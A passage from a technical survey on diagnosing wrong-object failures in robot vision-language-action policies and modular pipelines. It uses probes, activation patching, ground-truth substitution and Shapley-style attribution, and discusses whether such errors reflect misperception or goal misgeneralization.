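OpenVLA may be doing something similar. Jin and colleagues measured how much its next movement changed with the instruction. They counted a change only if it was larger than 95% of the changes caused by harmless rewording, so about 5% of rewordings would count. In the 180 pairs described by position, 9.4% of the changed instructions produced a change that large. In 300 longer comparisons with a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO, the arm approached the newly requested object in 69.7% of runs when asked for it and in 79.7% when asked for the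 original object. Other policies respond more to the instruction. When only the target's name changed, Octo, a smaller robot policy, changed its movement in 42.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for OpenVLA.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap in five VLAs. Probes on the later layers classified the type of prompt, such as a normal instruction, a negated one or none, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π₀.₅ was told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. The type of prompt is also much easier to decode than the object the prompt refers to.

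Their work on compressing activations gives another reason for caution. When they averaged π₀.₅'s activations over its 50 planned action steps before compressing and restoring them, the restored version reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the averages. But putting it back into the policy reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaging had removed differences between steps that the policy needed.

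### Changing activations

To test whether a readable state has an effect, a researcher can copy it from another run. This is *activation patching*. The robot looks at the same room twice, once with "the red key" (run A) and once with "the red ball" (run B). During run B, the researcher replaces some activations with those from run A:

h_B ← h_A.

If the robot now goes to the key, the copied activations influence its choice. Activations copied from a run with a reworded request for the ball should not change that choice.

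Another method adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction might be the average difference between activations for the two instructions. A researcher can also remove a direction u of length 1, using h′ = h − (h·u)u. Repeating the intervention with random directions of the same size shows whether any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

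In a simple stack of layers, copying one whole layer from run A reproduces run A's output, because later layers receive nothing else. This always works, so it is little evidence of where the network represents the target. Copying only a small part of the layer is much more informative when it works.

### A maze agent with a movable target

The clearest example comes from an agent that receives no instructions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese near the upper right corner. The researchers inspected a layer about halfway through the agent's network and found that 11 of its 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, tracked the position of the cheese.

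They then replaced the values of those 11 channels with values from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

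Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. For target squares throughout small mazes, the agent's average probability of taking each step towards the target was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

These results show that an inability to detect the cheese doesn't fully explain why the agent overlooks it. When the copied channels indicated cheese far from the familiar corner, the agent headed for the corner instead. The choice also depended partly on distance. Three measurements of distance in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

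In a further experiment, subtracting the difference between activations with and without the cheese made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese. Adding the same difference had no noticeable effect, so a researcher who had tried only addition might have concluded that the difference was irrelevant.

### Interventions in vision-language-action models

Early work on steering VLAs changed how the robot moved more than which object it moved towards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compared activations inside the network's layers with the vectors it uses for words, and found directions related to concepts such as speed and direction of movement. Changing these activations altered the robot's behaviour without retraining. This shows that some word-like internal features affect movement, but the paper doesn't test whether a robot told to reach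 "the red key" goes to the right object.

Jin and colleagues did test instructed objects, by patching layer 16 of OpenVLA in 100 target swaps. One way to score a patch is

recovery = 1 − d(patched, donor) / d(original, donor),

where d is the distance between two movements and the donor is the run that supplied the activations. A score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the donor's movement, and 0 means that it brought the movement no closer. The average distance to the donor's movement was 1.290 before the patch and 1.344 after it, which gives a recovery of about −0.04. The patch had an effect, but it didn't move the arm towards the donor's action. Jin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Since a complete copy of the layer should have reproduced at least the start of the donor's output, the patch probably covered only part of it, and other positions may carry the target.

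*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* patches four policies at successive stages, from the language encoder to the final output, to find where patching changes the actions. Its strict criterion requires a patch to recover at least half the difference between the actions and to pass a comparison with a patch from the wrong task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* patches the parts of π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions.

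Grant and colleagues report the largest effects, but these need careful interpretation. They tested π₀.₅, which has a vision-language model and an *action expert*, a separate network that generates movements. The researchers recorded the expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was doing another. By their measure, the arm followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. Random activations of the same size gave about 50%, the level expected by chance. Similar experiments gave only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

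They also tried this on a real robot arm. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the inserted activations. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations specify coordinates instead of an object. Their experiment shows that the final layers determine the movement, but it is weak evidence about how the policy selects an object. They replaced the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every position that produces an action, so almost nothing from the new scene could affect the output. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. The arm would therefore be expected to repeat its earlier movement to the object's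 old place. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object in its new place.

In another experiment, closer to the question, they gave five VLAs no instruction and edited the activations at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In four of the models, this restored the choice of task, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. But a task combines an object, a usual place and a movement, so restoring it doesn't show that the model has a state for the object alone.

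The same problem affects attempts to steer the choice of object. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) did this in π₀.₅ without giving it an instruction, and Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) changed both the model's grasp and its choice of object. Grant and colleagues argue that an object and its usual place occur together in training, so a feature that seems to represent one may represent the other. Moving the objects before applying the edit would help to show which one the feature represents.

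### Locating the fault

Probes and interventions are more useful together. The table shows how internal evidence could locate the fault when a robot asked for the red key goes to the blue one. Here, the robot's *target state* means the activations that mark one object as the one to reach.

| What the probes find | Where the fault probably lies | What an intervention should show |
|---|---|---|
| The keys' colours are unreadable or wrong | Perception | Correcting the colours sends the arm to the red key |
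| The colours and shapes are right, but the target state marks the blue key | After perception, in matching the words or choosing an object | Copying in a target state for the red key sends the arm there |
| The colours, shapes and target state are all right | Control | Only edits closer to the output redirect the arm |

The first row covers both detection and binding. If a probe can detect that red and blue are in the scene but not which key is red, the fault is in binding. Failing to read a colour is weaker evidence of a fault than reading the wrong one, because the network may encode the colour in a way a linear probe can't read. A more powerful probe might find it, but would also be more likely to learn to work out the colour itself instead of reading it from the network.

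"Control" in the last row covers both clumsy movement and a habit of going to a familiar place. The π₀.₅ policy whose attention followed a moved object while its arm went to the object's old location might belong in that row, if attention to an object counts as marking it.

Jin and colleagues use similar reasoning on 600 instructions that describe the target by its position, with a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, identifying the target. In 44.0% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL identified the target correctly but OpenVLA's first movement pointed towards the wrong object or was ambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL identified the wrong target in only 4.2%. Its success shows that the image and the words contained enough information, but OpenVLA may not have extracted it, so these results don't establish a fault in control. Jin and colleagues' probes of OpenVLA itself fit the last row better, although the patch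 failed, so it is unclear whether the probes found a state that the policy uses.

None of these studies has used a single robot to probe the colours of individual objects, find a target state and change it. The table therefore describes a proposed experiment, which would work only if the robot has a target state.

### A policy with no target state

Consider a policy in which each object attracts the arm, and the arm goes to the object with the strongest pull. An object gets 0.9 if its colour matches the instruction, 0.2 if its shape matches, and 0.5 if it is on the left, where the red key stood in training. The user asks for the red key in a room with a red ball on the left and both keys on the right:

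| Object | Colour | Shape | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Red key | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Blue key | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The arm goes to the red ball instead of the red key. Every colour and shape is correct, so the table of faults correctly rules out perception, but it can't settle whether the fault is in matching, choosing or control. A probe trained to predict the *instructed* object can learn to add the colour and shape terms and ignore place. It would then mark the red key, which suggests a fault in control. A probe trained to predict the object the arm *approaches* would include place and mark the red ball, which suggests a fault in matching or choosing. Both probes are accurate, but neither has found a target state, because the policy only adds up separate pulls from colour, shape and place.

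Interventions don't identify a single fault either, because two different changes each send the arm to the red key. Removing the bias toward the left side gives the key a score of 1.1 and the ball 0.9. Raising the value of a matching shape from 0.2 to 0.6 instead gives the key 1.5 and the ball 1.4. An engineer could reasonably describe the fault as too much weight on position or too little on shape.

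Real networks are at least partly redundant in this way. Mini and colleagues describe the maze agent's representation of its goal as redundant and distributed. Grant and colleagues split the activations of their VLAs into many features and switched these off one at a time. Depending on the model, switching off a feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, perhaps because other features carried the same information. An intervention that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the policy doesn't use the targeted property.

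In another test, Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the last layer of π₀.₅'s action expert that helped distinguish four tasks. A classifier based on this layer was 71.9% accurate, compared with about 25% for guessing. When they copied all 1,024 numbers from one task into another, the second task failed completely in four of five pairs. When they copied only the 20, the second task still succeeded every time in three pairs and 67% of the time in a fourth. They take this as evidence that the goal and the movement are separable. But copying 15 numbers associated with movement also had little effect, so changing so few numbers in the last layer may not matter, whatever they represent.

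A researcher should therefore call something a target state only if changing it redirects the arm to the newly marked object, even when that object is in an unfamiliar place. If the researcher finds no such state, reporting which changes redirect the arm, and how strongly, is more accurate than assigning the failure to one of the last two rows.

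## Failure records from modular and end-to-end robots

In a modular pipeline, an engineer can usually look up the robot's target without probes or interventions, because one module has to pass it to the next in a readable form.

### One request through a pipeline

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that fetches objects in people's homes. Before the robot starts, someone films the room with an iPhone. A detector draws a box around each object in the video, and the system stores a CLIP vector for each detected object in a 3D map made of 5 cm cubes. When a request arrives, CLIP's text network turns the object's name into a vector, and the system picks the cube whose vector has the largest dot product with the name's vector. A planner then finds a route that ends within arm's reach of that cube.

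Once the robot reaches the object, one model proposes grips for everything in view. A second model uses the object's name again to outline the object in the camera image, and the system discards any grip outside the outline.

The table shows an invented log from a similar robot. The user has said "Pick up the red key and drop it in the bowl".

| Part | What it outputs | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
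| Parser | object and destination | pick up "red key", drop in "bowl" |
| Detector | a box for each object | one ball, two keys, one bowl |
| Matcher | a score for each object | red ball 0.31, red key 0.29, blue key 0.24 |
| Map | position of the best match | 2.1 m ahead, 0.4 m to the left |
| Planner | a route | path ending 0.6 m from that position |
| Grasp | a grip | grip on the object at that position |

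The parser kept both "red" and "key", and the detector found both keys, but the matcher gave the red ball a slightly higher score than the red key. Every later entry in the record is correct for a robot fetching the ball. To confirm the diagnosis, the engineer can enter the red key's position by hand and see whether the robot picks up the key.

The log doesn't show why the matcher selected the ball. OK-Robot stores a separate vector for each object, which should reduce CLIP's binding errors, but some phrases naming a colour and an object still failed. "Orange soda can" didn't retrieve the intended can, but "metallic golden beverage can" did. "Red insecticide" also failed, while "red spray on brown shelf" worked. Liu and colleagues say that such failures generally occurred when several objects looked alike or had similar meanings.

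OK-Robot uses the phrase twice, first to find the object on its map and then to outline it. It could therefore also drive to the red key but outline and pick up a red ball lying beside it.

A robot's written goal can be right even when it is about to pick up the wrong object. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sends a camera image and the instruction to a vision-language model, which returns labelled boxes and a goal such as On(crackers, tray). Suppose the user wants the red key on the tray and the goal is On(red_key, tray), but the box labelled "red_key" surrounds a red ball. The robot will put the ball on the tray. It will do the same if every label is right but the model misinterprets the instruction and returns the goal On(red_ball, tray). The same model makes both mistakes in the same step, but a reader can tell them apart by checking the boxes and the goal in the log.

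Sometimes no single part is clearly at fault. SayCan, the system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a kitchen robot, chooses among short skills such as "pick up the apple". It scores each skill π by multiplying two probabilities,

p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π).

The first is a language model's estimate that the skill with description ℓ_π is a sensible next step for instruction i. The second is a learned estimate that the robot would complete the skill from the current state s. Suppose the user asks for the red key, which is small and hard to grip:

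| Skill | Sensible next step | Would succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red key | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Pick up the red ball | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot picks up the ball, although the language model scored the key three times as high. An engineer could attribute the error to the language model, for scoring the ball as high as 0.2, or to the formula, in which an easy grip can make up for the wrong object.

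### Replacing one part with the truth

A log shows where a trial went wrong, but not how much fixing that part would improve the robot. To measure this, researchers replace one module's output with ground truth, repeat the trials and record the increase in success rate. This is easiest in simulation, where the simulator already stores every object's identity and position.

Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *HomeRobot*, did this for the part that identifies objects. Their simulated robot had to find an object of a named kind, such as a cup, on one piece of furniture and move it to another. It used either a detector called DETIC or the simulator's own outlines and labels. These are the results for the version whose skills were all learned, with the share of episodes that got through each stage:

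| Stage | With DETIC | With true outlines and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 21.7% | 66.6% |
| Picked it up | 10.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the destination | 6.2% | 50.9% |
| Placed it there | 0.4% | 14.8% |

True labels raised overall success by 14.4 percentage points and first-stage success by 44.9. The first-stage gain is a better measure of wrong referents, but it still mixes two failures, because a robot that never notices the cup and one that goes to a bowl labelled "cup" both fail to find the object. The table makes grasping look easier than it is, since the simulation didn't model the gripper's contact with the object.

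Some of the 14.4 points may also come from how the skills were trained. Yenamandra and colleagues trained them on true outlines, so the substitution restored the kind of input they had learned from. The effect of a bad detector also depends on the system that uses its output. In a comparison without the learned skill for approaching an object, learned navigation found the object more often than hand-written rules when the labels were true (65.4% against 54.1%) but less often with DETIC (21.9% against 28.7%). The researchers attribute the rules' advantage with DETIC to their map of the room, which can compensate for some of the detector's mistakes.

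### Why the order of repairs matters

Suppose a robot's matcher chooses the right object in 50% of trials, and its gripper succeeds in 40% of attempts whichever object it reaches for. The faults are independent, so the robot succeeds in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of trials. Replacing either part, or both, with a perfect version gives these success rates:

| | Matcher as built | Perfect matcher |
|---|---|---|
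| Gripper as built | 20% | 40% |
| Perfect gripper | 50% | 100% |

The order in which the engineer replaces a robot's parts can change which one looks like the main problem. If the engineer replaces the matcher first, success rises by 20 points, and replacing the gripper then adds 60, so the gripper looks like the main problem. If the engineer replaces the gripper first, success rises by 30 points, and replacing the matcher then adds 50, so the matcher looks like the main problem.

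One solution is to average each part's gain over all the orders:

- matcher: (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points;
- gripper: (60 + 30)/2 = 45 points.

The two averages add up to the full 80 points, and neither depends on which repair came first. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. A robot's five parts can be repaired in 120 orders, but the engineer needs to test only the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of original and perfect parts.

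HomeRobot's results show the same effect, although its learned skills were an alternative to the hand-written rules, not ground truth. With DETIC and the hand-written rules, the robot succeeded in 0.4% of episodes. Replacing DETIC with true labels raised this to 5.1%, and then replacing the rules with learned skills raised it to 14.8%, so the skills seem to be worth 9.7 percentage points. In the opposite order, the learned skills added nothing, and true labels then added all 14.4 points. Averaged over the two orders, the labels add about 9.6 points and the skills about 4.9.

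In *TIDE*, a study of errors in object detectors, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) found that swapping the order of two corrections drastically changed how much each kind of error seemed to matter. The error they corrected last tended to look most important on their measure of accuracy. They recommend measuring each correction separately from the original system, because developers never completely remove one kind of error before starting on the next. For the robot above, this method gives 20 points for the matcher and 30 for the gripper, which an engineer with time for one repair needs to know. It leaves out the other 30 points, which the robot gains only when both parts work. Averaging gives half of those points to each part, which is a reasonable convention but gives the engineer no new information about the robot.

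Counting failures in a log also depends on order, because each failed trial is attributed to the first part that fails. In 100 trials, this robot would pick the wrong object 50 times and drop or miss the right one 30 times. The log would show 50 matcher failures and 30 gripper failures, the same numbers as replacing the gripper first. In 30 of the 50 trials attributed to the matcher, the gripper would also have failed if it had reached for the right object.

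### Breakdowns from real robots

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three designs in six homes, with 60 episodes each. The robot had to drive to any object of a named kind, such as a chair or a toilet. One design was modular and used a learned module to decide where to search. The table compares its record with those of the other pipelines.

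| System | Real trials | Successes | Faults that could lead to a wrong object | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-Robot | 171 | 58.5% | wrong object retrieved from the map: 9.3% of trials | difficult grasp pose 8.0%, hardware 7.5%, others |
| HomeRobot (learned skills) | 20 | 4 | object not found: 6 | picking up 5, finding the destination 3, placing 2 |
| SayCan | 101 | 84% (plan only) | language model: 65% of planning errors | estimate of what would succeed: 35% of planning errors |
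| Modular robot of Gervet and colleagues | 60 | 90% | object detection: 0 | depth sensor 5, other 1 |
| TiPToP | 173 | 118 | vision-language model: 6 | grasping 31, object shape 13, planner 5 |

Only OK-Robot's record has a category for retrieving the wrong object, and it was the most common single cause of failure. The percentages for its faults pool trials from before and after the researchers tidied the rooms, so they don't add up with the success rate. When the researchers kept only objects with unambiguous names and cleared the clutter, navigation failures, which include failures in searching the map, fell from 15% to 12% and then 4%. Failures in picking up objects fell from 25% to 13%. This suggests that many of the navigation failures came from matching the phrase to an object, not from driving, although the later rounds were also limited to easier objects.

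The vision-language model caused at most 3.5% of TiPToP's trials to fail, including those where it drew boxes in slightly the wrong place. More than half the failures were bad grasps, which the robot couldn't retry because it plans once and then moves without looking again. The model's share may be lower than in OK-Robot because TiPToP's model is much newer than CLIP, but the two teams also used different rooms and objects and sorted their failures differently.

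The count of zero object-detection failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Gervet and colleagues used six kinds of object, and any chair counted as "chair", so the robot never had to tell one chair from another by its colour. Testing only in simulation would have misled them about the robot's faults. The same design failed in 18.6% of simulated episodes, and errors in outlining and labelling objects caused more than half of those failures, partly because some objects were unrecognisable in the scanned homes.

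SayCan's figures measure how well it chose skills, before the arm moved. About 16 of its 101 plans were wrong. If the plan included "pick up the apple" and the arm then reached for an orange, the plan would still count as correct.

None of these tests systematically placed a red ball and a blue key beside a red key. The records give a rough idea of how often a pipeline confuses everyday objects, but not of how often it would fail on held-out combinations.

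### When no part names the target

An end-to-end policy has no matcher whose scores an engineer could read. The engineer can still record the gripper's path, the first object it touches, the object it finally moves and, in some designs, a subtask that the robot writes down before it acts. The path helps distinguish a choice from an accident. If the arm heads for the red ball from the start, the policy probably selected it, but if the arm brushes the ball on its way to the red key, the contact was probably accidental.

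People then have to interpret these recordings. For *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), annotators replayed logs and videos of every failed trial and labelled each trial with the earliest error that led to the failure. This works well when an arm misjudges a grip and then drifts off course. When an arm goes smoothly to the wrong object, the earliest visible error is the approach itself, and its cause was inside the network.

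*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), named after a small robot arm, groups failures as semantic or execution-related. Execution failures include unstable grips and movements that the arm repeats without progress. Of the policies compared, π₀.₅ had the lowest rate of semantic failures but a relatively high rate of execution failures. The distinction helps in deciding what to improve, but "semantic" can cover misreading the words, misperceiving the objects and failing to connect the two.

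Success rates are even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with a version of π₀.₅ in 165 trials per system, separate from the 173 in the table. Without distracting objects, π₀.₅ succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and TiPToP in 22. With distractors, π₀.₅ succeeded in 12 of 45 and TiPToP in 27. In one set of three increasingly confusing scenes, the robots had to put crackers on a tray. π₀.₅ succeeded in 3 of 5 trials in the simple scene, 3 of 5 in the medium one and none in the hard one, while TiPToP succeeded in all 15. TiPToP's developers ran these particular scenes themselves. Picking up the wrong snack would explain π₀.₅'s results, but so would clutter blocking the arm, and the paper doesn't break down π₀.₅'s failures. Shen and colleagues note that failures in an end-to-end policy are hard to trace to their source.

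Another option is to add a separate observer. In *VoLo* (2026), a vision-language model supervises a VLA and other tools, and can detect when a real robot has picked up the wrong object and make it try again. On the paper's benchmark, the full system succeeded in 41.80% of trials and a single VLA in 12.57%. The observer's reports could provide the missing record of wrong objects, but their accuracy depends on how well the observer itself recognizes a red key. The gain over the VLA alone was 19 to 29 points with the strongest models as supervisor, and 7 points with a small open model.

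### A stated subtask may not steer the arm

Some *hierarchical* policies turn the instruction into a written subtask and then into movement. If such a robot writes "pick up the red key" but goes to the red ball, we need to know that the written subtask controls the movement before we can conclude that the robot understood the request and moved badly.

*Actions as Language* (2025) expresses its policy as a product of three steps:

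p(a, m, l | o, L) = p(l | o, L) · p(m | l, o) · p(a | m, l, o),

where L is the user's instruction, o the camera image, l the subtask, m a description of the motion and a the movement. In this formula, the instruction affects the movement only through what the policy writes down. But the image enters at every step. If the red ball has always stood where the robot is used to reaching, the last step could produce the familiar movement from the image, whatever the subtask says.

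The movement network in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) receives the user's original instruction as well as the generated subtask. It learned from correct subtasks in the training data but gets only generated ones in use. If the generated subtask is "pick up the red ball", the arm might still go to the red key because the original instruction asked for it. The written record would then show the wrong target even though the robot went to the right object.

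Ordinary training doesn't prevent such mismatches. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that this training teaches a policy to reproduce recorded actions, not to carry out its written plan. At worst, the paper warns, the arm can pursue an entirely different subgoal from the planned one.

Written reasons may be even less reliable. *HALO* (2026) prompts a model with the overall goal, the planned subtasks and a list of arm movements, and has it write the robot's "internal decision-making logic" in the first person. Because the model already has the movements, it is explaining them after the fact. A policy trained on such text could learn to produce a plausible reason for a movement without using that reason to choose the movement.

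An engineer can check whether the arm uses the written subtask by changing "pick up the red key" to "pick up the red ball" while leaving the image and the user's instruction alone. If the arm changes direction, it is using the subtask, and if it doesn't, the subtask is a poor record of its target. SayCan's skills need the same check. The only language each skill receives is the text of the chosen skill, not the user's full request, but it could still ignore that text.

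### The same arrival in two records

Imagine that a modular robot and an end-to-end robot both go to the red ball instead of the red key because each matches the phrase to the wrong object. In the modular robot, the engineer finds the matcher's scores and records a matching error, or more loosely a detector error, and is unlikely to say that the robot had the wrong goal. With the end-to-end robot, an observer sees only that it goes smoothly to the red ball every time, behavior that fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

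The modular robot's trips also fit that definition. The failure therefore looks like a perception problem in one design and a goal problem in the other partly because the engineer can read different things in each.

But the design may change the cause of a failure as well as its label. In a pipeline like TiPToP, the planner goes wherever the perception module puts the target. It never trains on demonstrations in which the target is always on the left, so it can't learn the position rule as an end-to-end policy trained on them could. If so, the falls in π₀.₅'s success when distractors were present would reflect a kind of error that TiPToP doesn't make, rather than one it records under another name.

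Pipelines can also fail in ways that look like the position rule. OK-Robot doesn't update its map after the initial scan. If someone then swaps the red key and the red ball, the robot will drive to where the key used to be, much as several VLAs reached for the places where objects had been before researchers moved them. Rescanning the room would fix the error in OK-Robot, but a VLA that makes this error needs different training.

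The strongest evidence that the cause of failure can change with the design comes from Gervet and colleagues, who ran both kinds of robot in the same homes. The modular robot's few failures came mostly from its depth sensor, for example when a reflection in a mirror corrupted its map. The end-to-end robot succeeded in only 23% of episodes. Apart from collisions, it typically detected the right object but failed to stop near it, or kept returning to places it had already searched. These errors differ in kind from the modular robot's, and few of them look like trips to a wrong object.

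Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end robot's poor results to the difference between simulated and real images. Its network worked directly from camera images, while the modular robot's search module received a simplified map that looks much the same in simulation and in a real home. The end-to-end policy they tested in all six homes scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes. They emphasise a larger fall, from 77% to 23%, but the 77% came from a different version, which failed all ten of its episodes in a real home.

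The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the two robots differed in their training and in their networks' inputs. Gervet and colleagues suggest giving an end-to-end policy images that show only labelled regions such as "chair" and "floor". If that policy still drove up to a chair and failed to stop, unrealistic simulated images would no longer be a good explanation.

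## Perception failure, goal failure, or neither

A robot that goes to the red ball when asked for the red key can get one label from an engineer who has its log and another from an observer who sees only its path. There are at least four views of what has gone wrong:

- The robot misperceived the ball.
- It has the wrong goal.
- It sees well and pursues its target well, but it has learned the wrong meaning for the words.
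- The question has no single answer, because the label depends on how the observer describes the task and the robot.

### A mistake about the object

The argument for a failure of perception has three premises:

1. The agent is trying to do what the user asked.
2. An agent that is trying to reach the red key goes to whatever it takes to be the red key.
3. This agent went to the red ball.

It follows that the agent mistook the ball for the red key. We often reason this way about people. Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's black coat probably wanted their own and misidentified it.

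We have plenty of other evidence for the first premise when the agent is a person, but for the robot the main evidence is its training, where several different rules would have earned the same reward. The premise is also too easy to defend against contrary evidence. If an agent always goes left, someone could say that it is trying to reach the red key and mistakes whatever is on the left for it. If that reasoning were allowed, no behaviour could show that an agent had the wrong goal.

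A defender of this view can answer by looking for independent signs of a mistake. If an agent is confusing two objects, it should do so more often in dim light, at a distance, or when the objects cover only a few pixels. Poor visibility probably explains part of the maze agent's apparent preference for a yellow gem over a red line. If an agent goes to the ball just as often in bright light and at close range, this view has much less support.

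### Competent pursuit of something else

The argument for a failure of goal starts from behaviour instead:

1. An agent's goal is whatever its behaviour reliably and competently achieves.
2. This agent reliably and competently reaches the red ball.
3. The user asked for the red key.

The agent therefore has the wrong goal. The first premise is close to the definition that Shah and colleagues use. They took inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system because doing so helps predict what it will do.

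But this can turn any systematic misperception into a goal. Shah and colleagues discuss a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It then called any animal in snow a wolf, which they interpret as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. A colour-blind person who keeps bringing green socks when asked for brown ones makes a similarly systematic error without having the goal of bringing green socks.

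Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal and capability failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples of correct outputs. They argue that reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, allows a formal distinction between the two. But most vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations, which is a form of supervised learning, so the difficulty applies to them too.

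If "goal" is only a summary of behaviour, it can help us predict what an agent will do, but the prediction fails when the cause of the behaviour changes. Knowing that a robot skilfully fetches balls whenever someone asks for keys is useful, whatever the cause. But suppose a colour-blind person brings green socks when asked for brown ones. If someone labelled the socks, the person would start bringing brown ones, and we wouldn't have predicted that by assuming their goal was to bring green socks.

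### Different wants and beliefs behind the same trip

An agent that wants the red key but mistakes the red ball for it will go to the ball, and so will an agent that wants the ball and sees it correctly. We can't tell from the trip alone which explanation is right. For example, suppose an agent is in a room with a red key, a red ball and a blue key. It labels each object as one of these three, using each label once, and then goes to the object whose label matches what it wants.

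The three identities can be assigned in six ways, and the agent could want any one of the three, which makes 18 combinations. The agent goes to the ball in six of them, two for each identity it could want. If all 18 combinations were equally likely beforehand, the three possible goals are still equally likely after the agent goes to the ball.

The tester can assume that some combinations are more likely than others, but the answer then depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the tester gives correct vision a probability of 0.9 and each of the five possible mix-ups 0.02. If the tester starts by treating every goal as equally likely, then after the trip there is a 92% chance that the agent wanted the ball. If the tester instead starts 98% sure that the agent wants the red key, and gives each alternative 1%, there is an 80% chance that the agent wanted the key and misperceived the ball.

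Testing the agent on more instructions doesn't show whether its perception or its goal is wrong. Suppose "the red key", "the red ball" and "the blue key" each lead it to a different object. For each of the six ways the agent could see the three objects, exactly one set of meanings for the phrases gives these results. Even an agent that always reaches the right object might see the red key as blue and the blue key as red, if it has also swapped the meanings of the two phrases.

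Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all its rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore R and always output π. Observing more behavior therefore can't identify R, even if the observer learns what the agent would do in every situation.

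One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner chooses whatever it wants most.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and its planner always chooses the worst option.

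Each adds very little to a description of the behaviour, whereas they argue that a sensible account of human biases needs much more detail. Reversing both what the agent wants and how it plans, in any explanation, also gives another explanation of about the same complexity. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about rewards or rationality, which observation alone can't supply.

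This result only partly carries over to mistaken beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among human limitations, but their math has no separate term for beliefs, and a planner that ignores R is not an agent with a false belief. The 18 combinations give a similar result for misperception only if every mix-up is possible. The three absurd explanations don't involve misperception, so the argument about simplicity doesn't carry over directly.

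Real misperceptions are more constrained than planners. They depend on light, distance and resemblance, and they can change when the agent gets a better view. They should also affect other tasks that involve the same object. An observer who assumes these constraints can sometimes tell whether the agent has a mistaken belief or an unusual goal.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. They might be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The program can estimate how plausible each explanation is. Evans and colleagues emphasise that a few actions often don't identify a single set of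 preferences.

Economists have the same problem when they use people's choices to infer what they want. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate that in a problem with three states and three actions, six numbers describe the behaviour, but 34 describe the wants, beliefs and patience behind it. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about some of these to infer the others. In one study they describe, researchers assumed that tennis players serve to win the game, so that they could infer the players' beliefs about where to serve.

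Those beliefs are about what an action leads to, not what an object is, but the same trade-off applies to the robot. If we assume that its goal is the red key, we would conclude from the trip that it misperceived the ball, whereas if we assume that it sees correctly, we would conclude that it had a different goal.

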